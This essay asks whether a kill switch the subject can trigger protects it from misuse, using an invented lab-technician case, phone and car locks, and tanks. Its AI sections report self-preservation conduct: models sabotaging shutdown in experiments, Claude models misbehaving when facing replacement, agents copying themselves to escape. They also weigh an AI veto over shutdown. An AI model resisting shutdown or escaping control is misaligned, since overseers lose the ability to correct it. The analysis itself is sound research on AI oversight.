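# Whether a kill switch that its subject can trigger protects the subject against misuse of the switch

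## The question and the parts of a kill switch

A kill switch is a control for quickly stopping a machine or process when letting it run would do harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process once conditions turn hazardous. A remote kill switch gives the control to someone elsewhere. The owner of a stolen phone can disable it, a lender can stop the car of a borrower who has missed payments, and an AI company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers. Unlike a phone, a person would mind being shut down, and an AI system might at least behave as though it did. A subject that can see a shutdown coming may also start to suspect the people who hold the switch. Those people may answer that it has nothing to worry about, because it can trigger the switch too. This report asks whether that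 ability protects the subject against misuse of the switch.

In an invented case, Ruth is a technician at a research station that tests antidotes to nerve agents. One compound she handles can cause sudden, violent delirium, so the station requires everyone who works with it to carry an implant. Ten seconds after a radio signal arrives, the implant makes its wearer unconscious until a second signal wakes her. A duty officer in the control room holds the transmitter and acts on the director's orders. On Ruth's first day, the station told her that she could ask for shutdown whenever she liked, for instance if she felt an attack coming on. Two years later, she has found out that the director falsifies exposure records, and he knows that she knows. She begins to wonder whether he might use the switch because she has become inconvenient. When she raises this with the personnel office, they tell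 her that she need not fear the switch, since she has always been free to ask for shutdown herself.

Ruth is the *subject*, the party that the switch shuts down. The *controller* is anyone else who can operate the switch or order its use, which at the station means the duty officer and the director.

Ruth can currently make a *request*, but she has no *own trigger* or *veto*. To make a request, she radios the control room and says that she wants to go under, and the duty officer either sends the signal or refuses. An own trigger could be a wristband button that sends the signal directly, so that she could knock herself out at her bench without anyone's agreement. A veto would be a button that cancels the duty officer's signal during the ten seconds before the implant acts.

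Switches also fail in different ways. A *wrongful shutdown* is one that should not have happened, as when the duty officer mistakes Ruth's coughing fit for delirium and presses. A *missed shutdown* is one that should have happened but did not, as when Ruth has a real attack and breaks a colleague's arm while the duty officer is away from the desk. *Misuse* is a deliberate press for a reason outside the switch's purposes, as when the director has Ruth put under on the morning an auditor visits. Misuse nearly always produces a wrongful shutdown, but a director who presses out of spite might happen to do so at the start of a real attack.

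Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014) weighed the same two errors for tanks and missiles. The immediate worry was a switch that fails when someone needs it, and the bigger one was a switch that works when it shouldn't, for instance because an enemy hacked it. Reducing one error can make the other worse. For example, tanks start without an ignition key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and armies would rather risk an unauthorised driver than a tank that won't start.

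### Who holds which part

How worried Ruth should be depends on how the station has divided control of the switch: who can press it, who can order a press without touching the transmitter, and who, if anyone, can block one. It also depends on the grounds on which a press is allowed, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether anyone will investigate afterwards.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised most of these questions before they were asked about AI. At the time, carmakers were about to let police stop engines remotely, and Microsoft had applied for a patent on devices that would obey broadcast orders to limit themselves. In *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, Schneier (2008) asked who would have authority over his devices, how they would get it, what would stop them from abusing it and whether he could override them. He also asked, "Can they override my override?"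 Anyone offered a veto should ask the same question, because a controller who can cancel the veto is only delayed by it.

In a real case from a Maryland courtroom, different people held the parts. According to *Former Charles County Circuit Court Judge Pleads Guilty to Civil Rights Violation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, 2016), Judge Robert Nalley was presiding over jury selection in July 2014 for a man who was representing himself. The man wore a stun-cuff, a band that gives its wearer a disabling electric shock when an officer activates it. He ignored the judge's questions and read out a statement objecting to the judge's authority, standing calmly behind a table and threatening nobody. Nalley told him twice to stop, then ordered a deputy sheriff to activate the cuff. The man fell to the ground screaming.

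The judge ordered the shock, the deputy triggered it, and the man could block neither of them. Danger was the only proper ground for using the device, and there was none. The shock lasted about five seconds and was reversible in the sense that the man got up again. Federal prosecutors did the checking, and about a year and a half passed before Nalley pleaded guilty to depriving the man of his rights. He received a fine and a year's probation, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-judge will have to pay fine for ordering shocking of talkative defendant*, after a prosecutor told the court that the Constitution does not allow "a violation of rights based on annoyance". This use of the device on a man who was tiresome but not dangerous is very close to what Ruth fears.

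A switch can also hurt someone by mistake. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), the US consumer-finance regulator sued a company that serviced car loans and could disable borrowers' cars remotely. USASF's procedure was to sound warning beeps for the first four days after a missed payment and to disable the car once the borrower was five days late, unless the borrower had promised to pay. The company admitted to disabling cars in error at least 7,500 times, through programming errors, miscommunication between systems and human mistakes. In at least 5,200 of those cases the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, and in at least another 1,500 USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. Those borrowers had an assurance, as Ruth does, but it protected them only if the company kept accurate records.

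Here too, the checking came late. According to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*, the regulator's summary of the case, the court found the company liable in August 2024 and that November ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief, covering the car switches and four other practices. By then USASF had filed for bankruptcy. It never responded to the complaint, so nobody contested the regulator's account in court, though the company itself had admitted the figure of 7,500. Such a judgment may deter other lenders, but it doesn't help a driver at the time the car is disabled.

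With AI systems, the parts are more spread out. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish the organisations with technical control of a switch, which need not have built the AI system, from the officials who, under some recent policy proposals, could order them to use it. An operator might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and broader shutdowns affect more bystanders. They also want policymakers to ask how anyone will verify an intervention. That is worth asking, but checking that the incident has stopped would not show whether the order was proper.

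It may not be obvious what counts as pressing the switch. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building chips that run only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Withholding the message presses the switch, so anyone who can jam the message can press it too. Nitzberg also thinks that people would have to decide on a shutdown before they had all the information, so they could make honest mistakes even where the grounds are clear on paper. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation expects missed shutdowns. He told Hall that a company loses money and competitive position when it shuts a system down, so the incentives run against using a switch even where building one is trivial.

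### Three kinds of protection

When the station says the implant is for protection, it mostly means protecting other people from Ruth. Most kill switches exist for this reason, to protect against harm done by the subject. The implant might also protect Ruth from harm she would suffer while awake. The delirium may be terrifying, or a spill may burn her, and unconsciousness would spare her some of that. A request or an own trigger could plausibly help with both kinds of protection, because Ruth may notice an attack coming before anyone in the control room does, and she knows better than they do how much pain she is in.

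Misuse of the switch is a different danger, the only one at issue here, and Ruth would not face it without the implant. The personnel office's answer sounds better than it should because it relies on a reassurance that applies to the other two dangers. Someone who can always get out of a bad situation does have less to fear from it. But Ruth fears that the director will make her unconscious when she wants to be awake and talking to an auditor, and it isn't clear how being able to make herself unconscious helps with that.

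### Why AI researchers study off switches

AI researchers first studied off switches from the controller's point of view. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) noted that programmers could stop and modify the AI systems of the day at will, but worried about later systems that could interfere. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, since it can do more towards the goal while it runs. They called a system *corrigible* if it accepts or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and continues to behave this way as it changes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, illustrates the worry with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero doesn't know that anyone could turn it off and couldn't prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about its off switch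 and can disable it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants. Some of this theory is now company policy. Anthropic lists "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" first among the qualities it wants in its Claude models, and the word "appropriate" implies that some mechanisms might not be.

The *shutdown problem* is a smaller puzzle inside corrigibility. In Thornley's version, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. It leaves out further demands of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit literal buttons to real agents; they wanted a case small enough to do mathematics on. How pressing the problem is remains in dispute. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation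 and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models have been motivated to misbehave in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, whereas Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the evidence of resistance far too thin to support predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad also restates the problem so that it applies only in specified circumstances, and drops the rule against causing shutdown. (His "shutdown request" is the order that a human gives to the machine, so it runs in the opposite direction from Ruth's request.)

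Hardly any of this concerns a controller who presses the switch for bad reasons. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, says in a note that this is of course false, and sets aside the difficulties that follow. That is fair enough for his purposes, but it removes Ruth's problem, because she and the director want different things. Thorstad's version accommodates her case a little better. The form he cares about requires an agent to accept shutdown where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, which leaves open how the agent should respond to an order given for another reason.

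### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ruth and an AI system are in the same position on the points that matter most to the logic of the switch. Each works under a control that someone else can operate from a distance, and each may anticipate its use and act differently because of it. We can say this without settling whether machines have minds. Thornley allows readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things to imagine an agent that merely acts as if it wanted them, and his argument works the same way.

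Ruth's case differs from an AI's because there is only one Ruth and the signal stops all of her, while many copies of an AI model may be running at once. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026) notes that a business that stops its own AI service has not stopped every copy of the model elsewhere. Thornley adds that an agent might copy itself to new servers to escape. A full description of an AI shutdown therefore has to include which copies stopped.

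AI shutdown can also be a pause. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, discusses a "suspend button" where other writers discuss a shutdown button. Even retirement need not be final. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasts. The company would still decide whether to restart a model, much as only the control room can wake Ruth. A reversible shutdown may last forever if the only party able to reverse it prefers not to.

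Retraining has no good counterpart at the station. The director can dismiss Ruth or put her under, but he can't change her so that she stops caring about exposure records. A company can try to do roughly that to a model, so a controller who wants to get rid of an inconvenient AI system may never need the switch. Protecting the system against misuse of the switch would then protect it against only one of the things a controller could do.

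The largest difference is that nobody doubts Ruth has something to lose, while people still dispute whether an AI system does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company entertains the idea that its model might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) lists possible risks to the models' welfare among the drawbacks of retiring them, and describes "retirement interviews" in which the company asks a model for its perspective on its own retirement. The Decoder reports that the company does not commit to acting on the answers in every case. Even someone who is certain that an AI system has no interests can object to misuse of its switch, because the people who relied on the system, or on the rules about when to press the switch, do have interests.

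## The power to trigger and the power to block

Suppose that the station gives Ruth more than the personnel office ever said she had. She gets the wristband, and with it an own trigger, while the duty officer keeps the transmitter. It takes only three premises to show that the wristband does not protect her from the director:

1. Without the wristband, Ruth goes under whenever the duty officer presses.
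2. With the wristband, she goes under whenever the duty officer presses or she does.
3. The wristband does not change anyone's behaviour, so the duty officer presses on exactly the same occasions as before.

If the duty officer would have put Ruth under without the wristband, whether because she was having an attack or because the director wanted her out of the way, the duty officer will still press the switch, and one press is still enough. The wristband therefore prevents no shutdowns and adds the ones Ruth causes herself. She will suffer more wrongful shutdowns than before if she sometimes presses by mistake, and the same number if she never does.

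A request does even less. It may give the duty officer a reason to press, but the duty officer could already press without one.

The same logic appears in the design of safety systems for industrial plants. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the rule that if any *k* out of *n* parts can trigger a shutdown, avoiding a false one requires *n* − *k* + 1 of them not to trigger. With the transmitter alone, Ruth stays awake as long as the duty officer doesn't use it. Once the wristband is added, she stays awake only if neither device is used.

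A wristband that also alerted an outside inspector might help protect her, but the protection would come from the alert, which would work just as well on a wristband with no trigger.

### Four ways to divide the switch

The station could divide control between Ruth and the duty officer in four simple ways. In the table, C means that the controller presses and S means that the subject does. The percentages are invented to make the arithmetic concrete. When nothing is wrong, the duty officer presses 2% of the time and Ruth 1%. When Ruth needs to go under, the duty officer fails to press 10% of the time and Ruth 30%, because delirium impairs her judgement. The arithmetic also assumes that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

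| Design | Ruth goes under when | Wrongful shutdowns, when nothing is wrong | Missed shutdowns, when there is a real need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | C | 2% | 10% |
| Subject alone | S | 1% | 30% |
| Either one | C or S | 2.98% | 3% |
| Both together | C and S | 0.02% | 37% |

If either can press the switch alone, Ruth is wrongly shut down on 100% − (98% × 99%) = 2.98% of quiet days, and a real attack goes unanswered only when both miss it, or 10% × 30% = 3% of the time. If both must press, the rate of wrongful shutdowns falls to 2% × 1% = 0.02%, but a needed shutdown happens only 90% × 70% = 63% of the time.

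The wristband cuts missed shutdowns from 10% to 3%, which would be a good reason for the station to hand it out. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that people overseeing an AI system may misjudge whether to shut it down, or may want to keep enjoying its benefits, and a trigger that the subject controls could prevent some of those misses. But the wristband also adds 98 wrongful shutdowns in every 10,000 quiet occasions, all caused by Ruth's own mistakes rather than by the director.

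The designs' order by wrongful shutdowns is the reverse of their order by missed ones, so no design in the table is best on both. The full reversal depends partly on the figures chosen for the two people, but "either" gives fewer missed shutdowns and more wrongful ones than "both" whatever the figures. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a note on automatic shutdown systems by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes the same trade-off for sensors. In its example, a single sensor fails to act on 3.3% of real demands. Letting either of two sensors stop the plant cuts this to 0.14% but doubles the rate of false stops. Requiring both to agree cuts false stops by a factor of about 1,500 but doubles the missed demands to 6.6%. The problem is most extreme for nuclear weapons, for which Arceneaux describes an "always/never dilemma" in which the weapons should always launch when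 ordered but never without proper authorisation.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared the overall merits of these designs for selecting investment projects. In a polyarchy, a project went ahead if either of two firms accepted it. In a hierarchy, it went ahead only if two bureaus both accepted it. They showed that if all the evaluators are equally good, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones. The two systems treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree, so choosing between the systems means choosing what to do with mixed verdicts.

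With the invented figures, Ruth and the duty officer disagree in 34% of real emergencies and on 2.96% of quiet occasions. If a missed shutdown is exactly as bad as a wrongful one, letting either of them trigger the switch alone is better when more than about 8% of the occasions are real emergencies, and requiring both is better when fewer are. If a missed shutdown is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to just under 1%. Ruth and the colleague whose arm she might break would probably disagree about how bad a missed shutdown is compared with a wrongful one.

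### An escalator anyone can stop

The emergency button beside an escalator is an everyday case of the "either one" design, except that anyone can press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how it can fail in both directions. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, after the transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

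So giving everyone a button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. The table's 3% would be too low if Ruth and the duty officer each relied on the other to press the button. But a button that people notice attracts misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London's railway byelaws instead set a fine for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause.

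None of these measures lets a rider block someone else's press. A fine may discourage pranksters, and hiding the button may keep some of them from finding it, but a rider's own ability to press the button does not protect the rider from their misuse of it.

### When one party means harm

The table's percentages are averages, so they understate how badly each design can do. The director has no reason to want Ruth unconscious on most mornings, but he does on the morning of the audit. If the duty officer obeys him, the chance of a wrongful press that day is 100%. Ruth is then certain to lose consciousness if the controller has sole control or if either party can press. If both must press, or if only Ruth can, she loses consciousness only if she makes a mistake herself, and the chance of that is still 1%.

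Suppose Ruth is delirious, has a colleague by the throat, and does not want to stop. She will not press the switch, so any design that requires her press will fail. Under sole control or the "either one" rule, the duty officer can still stop her 90% of the time.

Choosing between the designs means choosing whom to protect, because those that protect other people from Ruth expose her to the director. If only Ruth controls the switch, the director cannot use it against her, but the station has no switch of its own. If Ruth and the duty officer must both press, the officer's button works only when Ruth agrees, and she may be least likely to agree when other people most need it to work.

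An AI system with a veto would pose the same difficulty. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. A model with a veto could block shutdown without sabotaging the mechanism. Perez cautions that such experiments show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

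A veto has one advantage over a rule that both must press, because Ruth will not always answer. If everyone always answered, "shut down if both agree" and "shut down if the controller orders it and the subject doesn't object" would give the same result. Sah and Stiglitz prove a similar equivalence between rules for accepting projects and rules for vetoing them, provided that it costs nothing to pass the verdicts around. But if Ruth is too confused to find her button, a rule that requires her press keeps her awake, whereas a veto lets the duty officer's signal through after ten seconds. A veto should therefore miss less than the table's 37% of real emergencies, and only the duty officer's own 10% if all of Ruth's misses come from confusion rather than refusal. It also protects her less, because if the director has her put under while she is asleep or her hands are full, ten seconds may pass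 before she notices.

### If the errors are not independent

People who work in the same building make some of the same mistakes. If someone falsifies an exposure reading, Ruth and the duty officer may both believe it and both press. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors set off by the sun's reflection, and two detectors facing the same window might both give this false alarm. They treat separately the fraction of failures that affect several parts at once. They also point out that a shared cause of one error need not cause the opposite error. A stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing when it should, but it won't make the valve close too early. At the station, a fault in the implant's receiver would make both Ruth's signal and the duty officer's fail, but it wouldn't make either of them press wrongly.

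This changes the figures in the table but not the argument that opened the section. If Ruth's errors overlap with the duty officer's as much as possible, the "either one" design produces 2% wrongful shutdowns and 10% missed ones, the same as if she had no wristband. If they overlap as little as possible, it produces 3% wrongful shutdowns and no missed ones. Wrongful shutdowns never drop below the 2% that the duty officer causes alone, whatever the overlap. The results of requiring both presses also vary fairly little, with wrongful shutdowns between zero and 1% and missed ones between 30% and 40%.

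### If people change their behaviour

The third premise is much easier to doubt. The duty officer and the director will both know about the wristband, and either might act differently because of it.

Even an honest duty officer might act differently depending on who else can trigger or block the switch. Sah and Stiglitz first compared their two systems with the evaluators' behaviour held fixed, then let the evaluators adjust to the system. In a polyarchy, each firm became pickier because it knew that nobody would recheck what it accepted and that the other firm had already turned down some of the projects reaching it. Sah and Stiglitz could then no longer be sure that the polyarchy accepted more projects, good or bad. In one of their examples, the polyarchy did better when most of the projects were bad, whereas with fixed behaviour a worse mix of projects had counted against it.

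Something similar might happen at the station. Suppose the duty officer sees Ruth on the monitor, coughing and swaying a little. If Ruth has a working trigger and has not touched it, that is some evidence that she is fine, so the duty officer might wait a few more seconds. Ruth's own mistakes add nearly 1% to her risk of wrongful shutdown, so the duty officer's rate of wrong presses would have to drop to about 1% for her total risk to fall below the original 2%. A wristband might achieve that, though it would be a large improvement.

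The duty officer might also become less careful, watching the monitor less because Ruth can look after herself. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists this kind of "social shirking" among three reasons the political scientist Scott Sagan gave for thinking that adding guards can make a site less secure. The paper's simulation supported only two of Sagan's three hypotheses, so the effect is worth looking out for but not established.

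All of this concerns honest mistakes, which the wristband could plausibly make rarer. It seems less likely to help against misuse. The director already knows that Ruth isn't having an attack, so when she doesn't press the wristband, that gives him no new information and no reason to wait.

The wristband could change the director's behaviour in two other ways. It could deter him, because Ruth could respond to a threat by shutting herself down at a moment that would hurt his interests. It could also give him a pretext, because he may find it easier to have her put under if he can say afterwards that she did it herself. Perez notes that when everyone present can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to work out later who did. Deterrence would make misuse less likely and pretext would make it more likely, so dropping the third premise does not by itself show that the personnel office's answer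 is right. That depends on facts about the director as well as on logic.

### Who gets the last word

If Ruth needs a power to block, a veto is the obvious request. But she might use it while delirious, so the station will want a way to bypass it, which raises Schneier's awkward question about overriding an override.

Suppose the station lets the duty officer cancel Ruth's veto by pressing a second button. She then goes under if the duty officer presses the first button and Ruth either doesn't object or is overruled. A duty officer who obeys the director's improper order to press the first button will presumably obey an improper order to press the second. Apart from a short delay, the rule therefore protects Ruth from the director no better than giving the duty officer sole control. If Ruth gets a second veto that cancels the override, she can block the switch again, even when she is delirious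 and has her hands round someone's throat. However many rounds the station adds, whoever has the last button can decide whether Ruth goes under once the duty officer has pressed the first.

The delay may help. If the override took an hour instead of a second, Ruth could talk to the auditor first. But an hour is also a long time for her colleague to wait during a real attack.

Schneier thought that remote control of devices would need "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". He asked whether the police would get "superuser" devices that nobody could limit and "supercontroller" devices that could limit anything, and what would happen when these fell into the wrong hands. He also gave an example close to Ruth's. If cameras obeyed a broadcast order not to take pictures, the police could use the order to avoid another Rodney King incident, in which a bystander filmed officers beating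 a man. Whoever has something to hide from a witness has the most reason to switch that witness off, and a system that always lets the police make the final decision would let them do so even when they are the ones with something to hide.

Schneier considered the problem much harder in open-ended systems, where many manufacturers and agencies each need some level of authority, than in closed, specialised ones such as aircraft electronics and military hardware. In a closed system, the designer can fix the order of precedence. According to Perez, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery fixes it so that a single human action starts the stop and the stop overrides all other functions. That rule is sensible for a machine that loses nothing by stopping, but applied to Ruth it would let anyone's press override her objection.

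The station might instead give the final override to someone outside the building, or let any two of three parties decide. Ruth would then no longer depend on the director alone, but she would need to know who appointed the outsider and whether the director can have that person replaced.

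## What a switch in the subject's own hands does protect against

Ruth might still want the wristband as protection against people other than the director. Suppose a rival laboratory kidnaps her to make her reproduce one of the station's antidotes. If she presses the wristband, she falls unconscious and can't do the work. If they start hurting her, she can press it to escape the pain. A switch that its subject can trigger can therefore prevent captors from using the subject and let the subject escape treatment worse than shutdown. Both benefits last only as long as the kidnappers lack the signal that wakes her.

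Phone owners have had something like the first protection for more than a decade, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

### A phone that a thief can't use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) applied to nearly all smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state. Each had to come with a lock that could stop an unauthorised person from making calls, sending texts, going online or using apps. The lock did not have to disable 911 calls. It had to survive a factory reset, so that a thief could not remove it by wiping the phone. It also had to be reversible, so that owners who got their phones back could use them. A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the lock risked a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

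During setup, the phone had to prompt its owner to turn on the lock, but an authorised user could decline or turn it off later. Only that user, or someone the user had chosen, could turn it off.

The legislature wanted the lock enabled on as many phones as possible because thieves cannot tell which phones have it on. If most do, stealing any phone is less likely to be profitable, so even owners who opt out benefit. The lock therefore protects owners mostly by deterring theft. Triggering it after a theft may keep the thief from profiting, but it doesn't return the phone.

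The owner of a stolen phone who switches it off usually loses little, because the thief already has the phone. Ruth's case differs in an important way, because she would be switching off herself, which would leave her helpless while her kidnappers decided what to do next.

### Whether the locks reduced theft

Apple added a kill switch to its phones in September 2013, well before California required one. Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that the number of stolen iPhones fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the next twelve months. The figures came from officials who had campaigned for the switches, but more detailed numbers from San Francisco are consistent with them. SFBay, a local news site, reported that iPhone robberies there fell from 1,559 in 2013 to 936 in 2014, while robberies of all smartphones fell from 2,368 to 1,728. This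 means robberies of other smartphones fell only from 809 to 792. If thieves had lost interest in phones generally, or the police had become better at catching them, those robberies should have fallen sharply too.

Other figures make the kill switch look less effective. San Francisco's robberies and thefts of every kind fell by 22% that year, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015), so the 27% fall for smartphones was not much larger than the overall fall. Results also varied widely between cities. Police figures in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* show that iPhone thefts fell by only 11% in Oakland and rose by 32% in Seattle. Some thieves may also have switched brands. In London, iPhone thefts fell by 24% in the months after Apple introduced its lock, while Samsung thefts rose by 3%, according to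 IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*.

It is harder still to credit the California law, as officials did in ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017), which reported that smartphone robberies in the city had halved since 2013. If that figure uses the same counts as SFBay's, more than half of the fall had happened by the end of 2014, before the requirement took effect. The law might have contributed to that earlier fall, since manufacturers knew it was coming. Nationally, Consumer Reports estimated that 3.1 million Americans had phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (Djuhana, 2015) suggests that this drop might be due to the bill's passage, ordinary technical progress, or the industry's work with federal regulators.

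The locks did not end the trade in stolen phones. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Thieves had found ways round the locks, and about 80% of the phones stolen in London worked again abroad. The city's police commissioner said in LBC's *'You need to give up'* that the share had fallen to 20% or less after Apple tightened its security in 2026 and turned the protection on by default. From January to August 2026, phone thefts and robberies were about a fifth lower than in the same months of 2025. But they had already fallen by 12% in 2025, before Apple's change, and the police were also raiding shops and chasing thieves on electric bikes.

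The locks probably reduce theft, at least of the phones that have them, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

The Metropolitan Police say that London's phone thieves now also target owners, posing as trusted organisations to trick them into revealing the passwords that unlock a stolen phone, and sometimes threatening them. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, warned that kill switches would probably have limited success if their effects were not permanent. A lock that the owner can undo is more convenient, but it gives a thief someone to threaten. Similarly, if Ruth's kidnappers find her unconscious, they have a reason to look for the duty officer, who can wake her.

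### Who else can press it

All of this assumes that the person who disables the phone is its owner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, questioned this assumption in a letter opposing the California bill, complaining that the bill was "not explicit about who can activate such a switch" (EFF, 2014). The bill uses the term "authorized user" throughout without defining it. Although the bill was meant to prevent theft, one subsection covers requests by government agencies to interrupt communications using the lock, a use unrelated to theft, and makes them subject to section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code.

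EFF had in mind an incident on 11 August 2011, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system that serves San Francisco, cut off mobile phone service in downtown stations for three hours of the evening rush, according to Mother Jones' *Getting Around BART’s Cell Service Shutdown (Updated)* (2011). Protesters had planned to demonstrate there after BART police shot a man dead. BART said that the organisers intended to coordinate by phone, and that a disturbance on busy platforms could endanger people. The protest did not take place, and Common Dreams (2011) thought the cut might have been why. BART's staff or contractors had switched off the power to the underground equipment and told the phone companies afterwards.

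*No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART* (Ozer, 2011) describes BART's cutoff as the first known case of a US government agency blocking mobile service to disrupt a political protest. The chairman of the federal communications regulator said that such cutoffs "must meet a very high bar", a statement the campaign group Public Knowledge quoted with approval. BART acknowledged in a letter to customers that it had cut off many passengers and their families.

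BART silenced phones without a kill switch in any of them. The incident shows that an agency was willing to do this for a contested reason, and EFF worried that the bill would give such agencies another way to do it, one that also worked outside stations. The ability to disable her own phone would not have helped a passenger on the platform that evening, because she wanted it to work.

California passed section 7908 in response to the BART cut. As passed, the law generally required an agency to get a court order before interrupting service for public safety. The judge had to find probable cause to expect unlawful use, and serious and immediate danger if the service stayed on. In an extreme emergency involving immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, the agency could act first and apply to the court within six hours, or within 24 if six was impossible. BART's cut lasted three hours,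 so an agency relying on the exception could have ended a similar cut before its application was due, although it would still have had to justify the cut later.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, emphasised this exception in a commentary published by Common Dreams in August 2014. It argued that police could declare a protest dangerous on their own judgement and disable every phone there, including those filming the police. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) moved the rules into the state's Penal Code. It kept the emergency exception but let people whose service an agency had interrupted ask a court to restore it. This remedy helps someone who has been cut off for a week more than someone who wanted to film an arrest.

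The best reply to EFF is that owners could opt out. Opting out protects them from misuse of the lock far better than a trigger of their own would, because a lock that isn't enabled is much harder to misuse. EFF answered that people rarely change default settings, and that owners who opt out lose their protection against thieves. Ruth can't opt out unless the station removes her implant.

Someone close to the subject could also misuse the switch. In Schneier's *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*, the EFF lawyer Hanni Fakhoury imagines an abusive partner who kills a victim's phone so that she cannot call the police or report the abuse. The exception for 911 calls addresses part of this worry, but a victim may also need to reach a friend or a shelter. The opt-out may not help her either. If her partner set up the phone and controls its account, he may be the "authorized user"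 who decides whether to turn off the lock.

Abusers misuse phone features related to the anti-theft lock. California Health Report's *Smartphones Double-Edged Swords for Victims of Domestic Abuse* (2016) describes how they can track victims through "Find my iPhone", the service that owners use to locate lost phones. IAPP's *Privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse* gives the example of an abuser who turns off a partner's phone service for a few days as "punishment". A 2022 federal law lets victims take their phones off a shared plan, but the phone company may then contact the account owner, who learns that the victim is planning to leave. Documented cases of a partner or government misusing the lock itself are much harder to find. Such misuse may be rare, or perhaps nobody records which feature an abuser used.

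### Tanks with an off switch

Jonathan Zittrain, then director of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, wanted to extend the idea from phones to weapons. His Scientific American article responded to the insurgent group ISIS's capture of Mosul, Iraq, in the summer of 2014, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. ISIS paraded the weapons and then used them to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders. Zittrain proposed that tanks, helicopters and similar equipment come with a remote switch, which might belong to the country receiving the weapons, the country supplying them or the United Nations Security Council.

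If Iraq had held the switch, it could have disabled the captured tanks during the parade, much as the owner of a stolen phone can disable the phone. It would have given up only tanks it had already lost. A recipient with its own switch still has to fear hackers, and its switch would not disable a second one that the supplier might have secretly kept. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, the interviewer asked Zittrain how an ally could be sure that the switch would not leave it vulnerable. He replied that such assurance might already be in question, and that a supplier with secret switches would presumably use them rarely to avoid destroying trust.

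If the supplier holds the switch, the recipient is in Ruth's position. Zittrain said this would turn weaponry "into a service rather than a product", but he thought it an advantage that the recipient would at least know the terms from the start. Knowing the terms helps while the recipient is deciding whether to buy. It helps much less ten years later if the two governments have fallen out and the recipient's tanks all depend on the supplier's goodwill.

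The Security Council version protects the recipient better. The supplier could not disable the tanks on its own, because the council would have to vote for it and any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution. Zittrain expected vetoes in most cases and thought the switch would work only where world opinion was sufficiently united, as it was against ISIS. A recipient with a reliable ally among the permanent members could therefore feel fairly safe from misuse, while one without such an ally would have to hope that nobody could assemble the votes. But the recipient could no longer act alone against a thief. Iraq would have had to wait for a vote, which any permanent member could have blocked, while ISIS drove the tanks to the dam.

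Zittrain also suggested replacing the kill signal with an expiry date. A tank would keep working after that date only if it received a coded renewal signal, which the supplier would send routinely unless someone had stolen the tank. He argued that a hacker could then do no worse than keep a weapon running too long. This seems too optimistic, because an enemy could jam the renewals, as it could the messages to Nitzberg's chips, and the supplier could withhold them. A long interval between renewals would make jamming harder but give thieves more time to use a stolen weapon.

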